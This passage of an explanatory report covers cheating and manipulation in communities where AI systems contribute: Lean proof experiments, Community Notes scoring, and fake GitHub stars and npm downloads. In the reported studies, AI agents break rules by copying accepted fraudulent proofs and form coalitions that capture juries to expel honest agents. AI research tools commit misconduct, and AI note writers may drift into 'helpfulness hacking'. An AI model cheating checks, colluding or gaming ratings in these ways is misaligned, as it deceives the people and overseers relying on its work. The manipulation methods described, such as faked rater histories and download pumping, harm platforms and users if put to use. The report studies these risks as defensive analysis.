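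In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that the system had accepted another agent's shortcut, compared with 4% when the shared record contained only legitimate work. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents broke the rule even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% after Vaid planted one violation, although warnings from honest agents limited its spread.

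The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the defective test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted shortcut. A community can therefore gain a lot by choosing its agents well, but an open platform usually can't control which models its contributors use.

These results show that accepting a bad file into a library teaches everyone else how to cheat and suggests that nobody minds. The models with a shared record leave out this harm, since a wrong good mark in them benefits only one cheat. Because other contributors can learn from the file while it remains in the library, removing it quickly may matter more than punishing its author.

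### Retraction and expulsion

A second Google DeepMind paper, "AI Agents Can Self-Govern", followed on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers again used 100 agents and 71 problems in Lean, but this time ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Most of the agents ran on newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon.

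New tools let agents retract a fraudulent proof from the library and expel whoever had submitted it, with juries deciding on the sanctions. In the runs that tested these tools, agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to watch one another. Without the tools, between 44% and 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, similar to the 48% (34 of 71) in the first study's documented run.

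If a community only retracts false proofs, a cheat loses the credit but is no worse off for having tried, and can immediately try again. If it only expels cheats, their work stays in the library for others to copy. If it does both, a cheat who is caught loses the credit for the fake and every future chance to earn more. Expulsion deters much less if cheats can return under new names, which a forum is much less able to prevent than a researcher running a simulation.

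Agents may be less willing to expel members in other circumstances. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents managed a shared fishery by writing laws as computer code and voting on them. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, they readily drafted laws to remove members but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately named the member it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in some future crisis.

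This reluctance may be to the agents' credit, since the victims in the fishery had done nothing wrong. It still suggests that communities that want to expel cheats should agree on the penalty before a case arises.

### How a bloc captures a jury

EconoTimes reports that a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over juries of peers and use them to remove honest agents.

A simple model shows why the danger grows so quickly near one half. Suppose that the system draws each jury at random from a large community and decides by majority, and that members of the bloc always vote together. The bloc then controls a jury with these probabilities:

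| Bloc's share of the community | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

Larger juries strengthen whichever group is in the majority, honest or dishonest. Expulsions add to this effect, because each honest agent removed increases the dishonest bloc's share of the next jury, and each bloc member removed reduces it. A community where the bloc makes up slightly less than half of the members therefore tends to expel the bloc, while one where it makes up slightly more than half tends to expel the honest members.

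A smaller bloc can win by chance if it can make unlimited accusations. With 30% of the community and juries of five, the bloc wins about one case in six. If it brings ten separate charges against the same honest agent, it has an 83% chance of winning at least one. A rule against trying anybody twice on the same evidence would reduce this risk. So would a penalty for failed accusations, but it would also discourage honest complaints.

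Corrupting half of a community is hard if each account belongs to a different person. But when accounts are free, an attacker can match 100 honest members by using a script to open 100 more accounts. EigenTrust and similar measures limit this kind of collusion by giving new accounts no weight until trusted ones vouch for them, and a jury system could choose its jurors in the same way.

### Judges from outside

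EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than ordinary peer juries. This makes sense because a bloc can't increase its share of a jury by adding members to the community if the jurors don't come from the community.

But somebody has to appoint those jurors, and whoever does becomes a target for corruption. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested this with a simulated society in which agents from several organisations could commit crimes and report one another. One organisation could host a central judge for all of them. The judge protected everyone as long as its host was honest. When the host cheated, the judge let through 71 crimes by the host's own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against those agents. It also upheld all 55 of the host's false reports against innocent agents.

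The agents did nothing to protect themselves from the dishonest host. Reporting was risky even apart from the corrupt judge, because criminal agents later targeted the agents that had reported them. The study used a single model, fairly short runs and one main offender whose instructions prompted it to misbehave, so the counts are weak evidence of how often hosts would cheat. But they illustrate how complete the damage can be when one party decides every case.

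A bloc needs about half of the members to control a peer jury, while a single dishonest host can corrupt a central judge. Which is safer depends on whether it is easier to fake accounts or to corrupt the judge. Fake accounts are probably the greater threat on an open forum, but the host may be the greater threat on a platform run by a company with its own products to promote. Drawing the jurors for each case from several independent organisations would guard against both.

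Paglieri and colleagues draw their proposals from the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishing villages, farmers and others manage resources they share. They recommend sanctions that grow with repeated offences, a way to settle disputes, and a say for members in making the rules. Graduated sanctions help where judges make mistakes, because an honest contributor who is wrongly convicted for the first time gets only a light penalty. But a cheat with many accounts can get that same light penalty on each one.

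According to The Next Web, the researchers don't think a better checker would have been enough for DeepMind, because cheats can look for new flaws faster than people can fix them. That seems too pessimistic for formal proof. *Eureka* (2026), a public service that writes Lean proofs, compares each proof with the original problem in separate, isolated environments. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are unchanged, rejects unapproved assumptions, and then runs the proof through Lean's core checker again. This should stop most of the fakes before they reach a library. The argument for institutions is much stronger in fields where nobody can build such a check.

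### What formal proof can show about other fields

Lean made the DeepMind experiments unusually easy to interpret. Once somebody questions a proof, anyone can re-examine it, and competent examiners should agree about whether it solves the problem. Jurors don't need to trust the accuser or know the author's record. The researchers can also count the frauds afterwards, so they can report that agents caught all of them.

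*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that a successful check establishes that a proof is correct relative to the statement as written. That statement may still not capture what somebody wanted to know. The Decoder reports that a DeepMind research system produced 50 solutions that were formally correct but "mathematically empty", because it had interpreted each question in a way that made the answer trivial. Human experts were needed to recognise the problem.

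Most shared knowledge has no such checker. At a conference on research integrity, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University described two AI tools that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. NDTV reports that both had engaged in misconduct, which took "a lot of sleuthing" to find. A jury of busy volunteers could easily have missed it.

Juries that make mistakes produce much worse results than the DeepMind runs would suggest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 contributions are fraudulent, that a jury of five examines each one, and that each juror independently misjudges one case in five. The majority is wrong about 6% of the time:

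| Jurors | Frauds caught, of 50 | Honest contributors convicted, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Five who never err, as with a perfect checker | 50 | 0 |
| Five who err independently one time in five | 47 | 55 |
| Five copies of one model that err together one time in five | 40 | 190 |

Juries in the second row catch nearly every fraud, but more than half of the people they convict are honest. DeepMind's finding that agents punished nobody unfairly therefore depends heavily on Lean, and a platform for medical or programming advice probably wouldn't get the same result. Such a platform could do better if its juries heard only cases with some evidence, because fewer honest people would then face a jury.

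It would also save a lot of work. In the running example, one check takes 20 minutes, so five jurors would spend 100 minutes checking an answer that saves its reader 120 minutes. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science, and juries would worsen that bottleneck.

Technical failures can also make records of AI judgments misleading. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search for mathematical proofs in which three AI models reviewed each attempt without a formal checker. In one case, two reviewers correctly rejected a wrong attempt. The third never judged it because its connection failed, but the system stored the failure as a rejection, so the record looked exactly like a unanimous verdict. If a platform based reputations on such records, an unreliable connection could lower an honest contributor's standing.

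Some of the findings probably carry over to subjects other than mathematics. Agents copied cheating after the system had accepted it, both in Lean and with Vaid's defective test, and that process doesn't depend on mathematics. Jury capture should be at least as dangerous in other subjects. The coalition in DeepMind's simulations removed honest agents even though their proofs could be checked. On a forum about nutrition or history, the victims would find it much harder to show that a verdict was false.

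Deciding in advance what would count as evidence can substitute for a checker. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes AITRAP, a society of AI agents with a permanent public record of who posted what and when. An agent can register a claim about a pattern in the data, and others can challenge it under fixed rules, with something of value at stake. The agent making the claim may also specify beforehand what result would prove it wrong. In the case the paper follows, that result occurred and the agent withdrew the claim under its own terms, so nobody had to convene a jury or judge anyone's honesty.

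This approach works for predictions that later data can test. In AITRAP, though, the operators changed the incentive rules twice during the nine days of observation, and a single refuted claim isn't enough to tell whether authors would cooperate as readily if they had more to lose. Authors can also protect themselves by choosing tests that their claims are almost certain to pass, so other agents would need to judge whether the tests were fair.

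## Field evidence from Community Notes, where AI writes and people rate

In the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate these notes to decide which ones the public sees. AI systems have written some of the notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones are shown. Unlike a Lean proof, a note usually can't be checked automatically, so the system depends on its raters.

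### How contributors earn standing

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for joining. A person needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can only rate notes. Their "rating impact" rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually gets and falls when it doesn't. Once it reaches 5, they can write notes too. Writers have a separate score that rises when raters find their notes helpful, so a good writer doesn't automatically count as a good judge.

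Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then marks the note Helpful or Not Helpful, and X displays Helpful notes under the post. Most notes qualify for neither label and stay in a third category, Needs More Ratings.

Some people's ratings stop counting. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older page of X's documentation, gives a rater's score as

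(*s* − 10*h*)/*t*.

Here *t* is the number of eligible ratings, *s* is the number that matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of times the rater approved a note that others overwhelmingly considered abusive. The final round of scoring ignores ratings from anyone who scores below 0.66. A rater with 27 matches out of 30 scores 0.90, but approving one such note cuts that to 0.57. A rating is eligible only if it arrives before the note gets its status, so nobody can build a record by copying known results. Writers can't improve their scores by deleting failed notes either.

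### The bridging equation

In the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve notes by their political allies, so X switched to bridging, which ranks content by approval from raters who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name, is the source of the algorithm. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

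*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. *μ* is the general tendency to approve of notes, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings together, without data on anyone's politics, so raters who often disagree end up with opposite viewpoints.

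According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the basic rule is to display a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, and nobody is unusually lenient. Let *μ* be 0.17, the value that the algorithm produces from X's full data. Two notes on the same post receive 100 ratings each:

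| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Total approval | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.33 | −0.5 | No |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.53 | 0 | Yes |

Note A's average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the best fit satisfies

0.17 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.17 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.

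Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.33, and subtracting them gives *f*ₙ = −0.5. Note B averages 0.7 on both sides, so its helpfulness is 0.7 − 0.17 = 0.53. Note B scores higher with less approval because its approval comes from both sides. A thousand more approving votes from the left would leave note A at 0.33, since the left's average is already 1.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. It therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint rather than the note's merit where possible. In this example, the penalties lower both notes' helpfulness scores, but note B still passes and note A still fails.

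### Letting AI write but not rate

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and AI submit notes to one pool and only people rate them. They argue that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. Three of the nine authors worked for Community Notes. X announced AI writers on 1 July 2025 with the words "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", as The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reports.

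The proposal also includes a way to train the AI writers. A model would learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and use those predictions to estimate the draft's *i*ₙ. The AI writer would then learn to write drafts with higher estimates. Li and colleagues warn that this could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or notes in a single bland style. They also warn that a large volume of AI notes could overload raters and discourage human writers.

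*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI writer gains entry by first submitting 50 trial notes to automatic checks. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. People make the final decision after this initial screening.

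After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, the share of its recent notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If eight of a writer's last ten decided notes were Not Helpful, its limit drops to two. A new writer can submit at most ten notes a day, so a writer at the maximum that cheats and starts again under a new account could lose 490 notes a day. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes and 19 were still active in June 2026.

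### A field test on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Both are at MIT and had worked on the 2025 proposal. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

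| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Helpful, all notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated Not Helpful, all notes | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Rated Helpful, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.58% | 22.79% |
| Rated Not Helpful, notes written within an hour of each other | 2.11% | 6.05% |
| Average helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

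People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but X gave the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it as misleading. On posts that had both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm's penalties pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, the gap in Helpful ratings nearly disappeared. The comparison included only 405 notes, so there could still be a modest difference in either direction. With equal exposure, AI notes were probably about as likely as human notes to appear, and less likely to be rejected.

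Individual ratings favoured AI notes more clearly. On average, 80% of the ratings that left-leaning raters gave an AI note were "helpful", compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. The advantage was smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post. These raters gave both notes the same mark 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

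X labels AI notes, so raters could know that an AI wrote them. In the laboratory games, people gave less to players they knew were bots. Any such prejudice on X was too weak to outweigh whatever raters liked about the AI notes, but we can't measure it without unlabelled AI notes. It is also easier to be fair when rating a note, because the rater doesn't have to give the bot anything.

The AI was weakest at judging whether a post needed a correction. The tag "note not needed" appeared in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire or opinions literally.

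*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street Institute, seems to contradict the field test. It studied 24 AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Much of this gap may exist because the AI writers worked on posts where a note was already likely to succeed. The AI and the humans mostly wrote about different posts, and in the field test X displayed 18.02% of the human notes on posts that users had flagged, about twice the rate for human notes in general.

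### AI writers at scale

By September 2026, X was displaying 86.0% more notes per day than before AI writers arrived, according to Miller and colleagues. They compare the 28 days up to 1 September 2025 with the 28 days up to 20 September 2026, counting notes by people and AI together. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own product. The figure also reflects anything else that changed during the year, such as the news or the number of active raters, and it doesn't measure how many of the notes were accurate.

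Over four weeks in June 2026, the platform's own AI system, the Community Writer, proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X displayed, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, one of them trained on notes that people had found helpful. Other models then reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings. Deletion saves raters' time, but it also removes many weak notes before they can count as Not Helpful, so a low rejection rate is weaker evidence of quality for this writer than for others. Deleted notes still count against its quota.

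Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as adding to human work. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes, which they take to mean that people felt no need to propose an alternative. But someone who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another, so we can't tell from this figure how many of those posts people would have covered without AI. R Street Institute offers better evidence, reporting that human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 to more than 8,000. That period ended, though, before AI writers produced half of the displayed notes.

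People may also lose interest. Truong and colleagues report that the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4%. The decline began before AI writers arrived, but they could speed it up. According to a study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, first-time writers are more likely to stay if X displays their note, which is less likely if an AI has already written a good one. The same people also rate notes, so the system could lose raters as well as writers.

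Control over what raters see is also becoming concentrated. An early count in Columbia Journalism Review attributed between 5% and 10% of the notes displayed each day to eight AI accounts. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that the growing number of displayed AI notes shows that people value them. Raters can block notes, but they can approve only those that somebody proposes. The platform writes more than half of the displayed notes and sets the quotas and scoring rules for its competitors. It defends this arrangement by saying that the Community Writer has the same public access and quotas as other AI writers, and that outsiders can inspect the code and data.

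### Raters who vote to mislead

Bridging is meant to stop one side from winning by outnumbering the other. It works less well against people who want to block notes, because either side's disapproval can keep a note off the site. In the worked example, suppose 30 more right-leaning raters join the 100 who judged note B, and all of them call it unhelpful. The right's average falls from 0.70 to 0.44, *i*ₙ drops just below 0.40, and X doesn't display the note.

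Truong and colleagues tested this kind of attack on X's actual code, using simulated ratings so that they knew which notes were truly helpful. Each run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They first added bad raters who independently voted down anything helpful enough to display. When these made up about 12% of raters, every note the algorithm displayed was unhelpful.

X's filter removed most of the bad raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they had shifted the consensus that the filter uses to identify them, so it stopped removing them. In DeepMind's simulations, a dishonest bloc needed about half of a community to capture the peer juries. A bloc can damage Community Notes with far fewer members because it only has to prevent agreement.

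In another test, coordinated raters voted down only helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of those notes, while notes from the other side appeared as usual. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes by coordinating.

X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 real accounts, each of which should have its own history and phone number. Blocking a single note would take far fewer, because the median human note in the field test had only 51 ratings. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how the algorithm fails than of how many accounts an attacker would need.

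The older documentation also suggests that an attacker could do this repeatedly without penalty. A rater's score counts only notes that end up Helpful or Not Helpful, so hostile votes that leave a note in Needs More Ratings never count as mistakes. An attacker could keep a good score by rating most notes honestly and voting dishonestly only on the notes that matter to them.

Bridging also makes accounts that seem to belong to the other side valuable. In the simplified equation, approval from four raters with right-leaning records would raise note A's helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.41, and it would pass. The real penalties would make this harder, and genuine right-leaning raters could still vote the note down. But a language model can build a right-leaning record by rating hundreds of notes as a right-leaning person would. An AI writer's owner has a particular reason to try this, since more Helpful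 notes bring a larger quota. X can label the AI writers that use its official interface, but a model's vote looks like any other. Enforcing the rule that only people rate therefore depends on proof that each rater is human.

Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from all sides and looking for raters who undervalue notes that X has displayed. A sudden fall in the number of displayed notes from one side could also reveal an attack. In the simulations, attacks cut the share of targeted notes that appeared from about 20% to 1%. However, the platform would need an independent way to tell which side a note is on, because the attack also distorts the algorithm's estimate of *f*ₙ.

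### Too few ratings

Even with honest raters, the algorithm suppressed 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the best realistic simulations. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it suppressed only 1.3%. Ratings on the real system are far sparser. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes with the status "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than the ten ratings effectively required for display. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that X displays no note on 91% of the posts for which somebody has proposed one. Notes have tended to appear only after a post has received about 80% of its engagement.

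AI writers can use raters' time more efficiently. R Street Institute calculates that people cast 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human note displayed. At its assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, that is nearly 8 hours of volunteer work per displayed AI note and nearly 23 hours per human one. Part of this difference must come from the choice of posts. Unnecessary AI notes still take up raters' time. Raters used the "not needed" tag on AI notes about 277,000 times in seven months, which R Street Institute puts at 6,900 hours of work.

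The think tank recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that rating all 7,040 neglected AI notes would lead to about 6,200 more notes being displayed. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the notes raters passed over are as good as the ones they chose. Favoring established writers would also make it harder for newcomers to get noticed. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing notes by precedent, and Li and colleagues suggest adapting approved notes to similar posts. Reusing notes would save a lot of work when the same false claim recurs, but it would also spread mistaken notes.

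People can also improve an AI's draft instead of choosing between finished notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note on a flagged post and contributors rate and refine it. This makes better use of a rater who knows what is wrong with a note, but requires more work from each volunteer.

### Broad approval and truth

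The equation has no term for accuracy, so a true note that only the left accepts gets the same score as a false one. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared, and research that attributes such failures to polarisation. Bridging can also promote false notes, because a note that fits a mistaken belief shared by both sides can win broad approval.

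Notes that raters approve have often been accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers. An AI writer trained on ratings may learn to produce whatever raters reward, including a neutral tone and impressive sources, without its accuracy improving as much as its ratings. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking".

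The field test gives a small reason for concern. Raters praised the AI's sources more often than people's, yet in critical ratings they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). Raters may also miss some errors, because a thorough check can take much longer than the minute and a half that R Street Institute assumes for a rating.

Raters may also rely on the same AI that wrote the note. In the field test, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok's account on X as a source. A rater who asks Grok whether a Grok-written note is true may get the same error back. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters both do this, they would appear to agree independently. Bridging can cancel out opposite political biases, but it can't remove an error that both sides got from the same model.

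None of the three evaluations of AI writers had experts check whether the notes were true. X could pay independent experts to check a random sample of displayed AI notes, including their sources. If about 95% were accurate, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points. At an hour per note, that would take 400 hours, about 1% of the 43,100 hours that the R Street Institute estimates volunteers spent rating AI notes in seven months.

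## Field evidence from open-source code, encyclopedias and review sites

X invited AI systems to write Community Notes, labelled them, and limited how many notes they could submit. Most other sites had made no such preparations when AI-written work began to arrive. Some of the best records of what followed come from open-source software, because GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, publishes data on much of what its users do.

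### Bought stars

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show appreciation, and programmers often look at the number of stars when choosing software. Projects used to earn stars by being noticed and liked, often after months of work. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists merchants who were selling stars in July 2024 for $0.10 to $1.62 each, some promising delivery within hours.

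Hao He and colleagues built a detector called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024. It flags accounts that star one project and then do almost nothing else. It also flags groups of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with each project getting at least 25 of the group's stars within 30 days. Using both patterns, StarScout found six million suspected fake stars.

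Some of those stars went to projects that hadn't bought any, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. StarScout therefore flags a project only if it received more than 50 fake stars in one month, those made up over half of its new stars that month, and fake stars are more than 10% of its overall total. It flagged 18,617 projects. In July 2024, the worst month, flagged projects made up 17% of all projects that gained 50 or more stars.

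By January 2025, 90% of the projects StarScout flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, so it was clearly finding something bad. Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were probably disguised malware.

The number of fake stars StarScout missed is much harder to estimate. StarScout found 81% of the projects in one known malware campaign, but other campaigns may be subtler. A merchant who delivered 100 stars at 20 a month would not produce the monthly spike StarScout requires. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the projects it flags, it would wrongly flag more than 180, so He and colleagues don't consider its evidence enough to punish anyone.

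Buying stars seems to do little to win a project lasting users. A project that gained 1% more fake stars in one month tended to gain 0.07% more real stars in the next, about a fifth of the gain that went with 1% more real stars. From the third month on, the association was negative. This doesn't prove that the fake stars drove people away, since a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the code. Field experiments can separate the two explanations. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports that signs of popularity had no impact on downloads in experiments on GitHub and on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

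However, a malware author doesn't need to keep users for long. About 84% of the accused projects were active for less than ten days, which is long enough to infect a few people who trusted the star count.

### Faked downloads and dependents

Programmers also judge a package by its downloads. A download on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, used to suggest that somebody wanted the code, but the counter includes downloads by machines. *Download pumping* describes how the security company Tenable raised a test package's count to 17,000 in about an hour with an ordinary office laptop.

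Attackers can also raise a package's download count without downloading it themselves, because security scanners and mirror sites automatically fetch each new version. Tenable published many versions of a package, changing only the version number, and each received about 136 downloads. At that rate, 74 such updates would produce 10,000 downloads.

Attackers used this technique with a malicious package called ambar-src. They published 428 harmless versions in two hours and added the malicious code three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads. The updates also gave the package a long release history, which made it look carefully maintained.

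A larger operation used many throwaway GitHub projects that repeatedly reinstalled its packages. According to the security company Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), researchers at JFrog tracked the operation for six months and found two dozen packages with more than 370 million combined downloads, almost none of which were by real people.

One of those packages, indexed-btree, imitated a legitimate package called sorted-btree. Malware often runs during installation, but npm had recently stopped running installation scripts automatically. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026), the attackers instead hid their code in an ordinary function, where it ran only when a program used the package. The operation may have brought in about €231,000 in cryptocurrency.

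Tenable recommends ignoring download counts and waiting three or four days before installing anything new, because scanners usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. Going unflagged for that long is harder to fake than a high download count, since the package has to withstand inspection. But waiting works only against malware that scanners find quickly. The first version of indexed-btree appeared on 18 June 2026, and an attacker can let a harmless package age before adding anything malicious, so the wait has to start again with every new version.

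Another possible replacement is to count a package's dependents, meaning other software that uses it. He et al. suggest using such signals of real adoption, and few of the projects that StarScout flagged had any dependents. But people also fake dependents when they benefit from doing so. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, 2025) examined a trial of tea, a system that rewards maintainers according to their software's impact. Cheats could publish large numbers of packages just to add dependents to another package. Most of the projects that tea ranked highest had since disappeared from npm or been replaced by a security placeholder.

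Faked popularity may still do less harm than the hijacking of packages that are already popular. Researchers at the data company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports that only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads. Downloads show how far the malicious code could have spread, and many of them may have infected nobody. Even so, the figures suggest that a better measure of popularity would not solve the larger problem, because hijacked packages had legitimate reputations before attackers took them over.

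### Rewards that attracted false reports

Stars and downloads can mislead people choosing software, and false bug reports take up maintainers' time. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. A detailed report once showed that whoever wrote it had studied the code, but AI can now write one about a function that doesn't exist.

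ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that curl received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026. In his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, curl's founder, Stenberg, says that fewer than one in twenty reports are useful. If each report took 20 minutes to assess, the maintainers would spend more than 400 minutes assessing reports for each useful one they found.

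Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Arithmetic supports this explanation. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $1,000 reward is worth a dollar on average, which is too little to justify spending a day inventing a convincing flaw but enough to justify spending a minute prompting a model.

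The project didn't object to AI as such. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that Stenberg knows of more than 100 good AI-assisted bug reports that led to corrections. A ban on AI would have excluded these, whereas ending the payments removed the main reason to submit careless ones. Honest researchers also lost their pay, and some may now look for flaws elsewhere. Models have improved since January 2026, so the proportion of useful reports may have changed.

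The curl project also threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time. This could deter someone who uses their real name, but it means little to someone with a throwaway account. It may also put off a beginner who has found a real flaw but isn't sure of it.

### Vouching for contributors

Some projects now judge the person before looking at the work. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this called Vouch in early 2026. A person can contribute to a project only if a trusted member has vouched for them. Trusted members can also block someone by denouncing them. Hashimoto argues in Vouch's description, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, that submitting a change once took enough effort to justify some trust by default, and that AI has removed this barrier.

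Each project that uses Vouch decides who deserves a vouch and what a vouch allows. In theory, the system protects a project well against false identities, since 1,000 new accounts are useless until a trusted member accepts one. As in Friedman and Resnick's model of easily replaced pseudonyms, this protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A student who knows nobody in the project may have no way to get a first patch read, however good it is.

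It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes how projects can accept one another's lists, so that someone who has earned trust in one project doesn't have to start again in the next. But sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose 20 projects honour one another's vouches and each has a 5% chance of being fooled by a particular cheat. If their errors are independent, a cheat who applies to all 20 has a 64% chance of fooling at least one and so getting into all of them. A false denunciation could spread in the same way. It would be safer to share vouches only among projects that choose their members carefully, and to treat an outside denunciation as a reason to look more closely.

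Vouch's existence shows which defence some maintainers prefer, but not whether vouching improves the code or keeps out more cheats than honest newcomers. To find out, somebody would have to compare similar projects with and without vouching, and count the good contributors who gave up as well as the bad ones who stayed away.

### An AI agent attacks a maintainer

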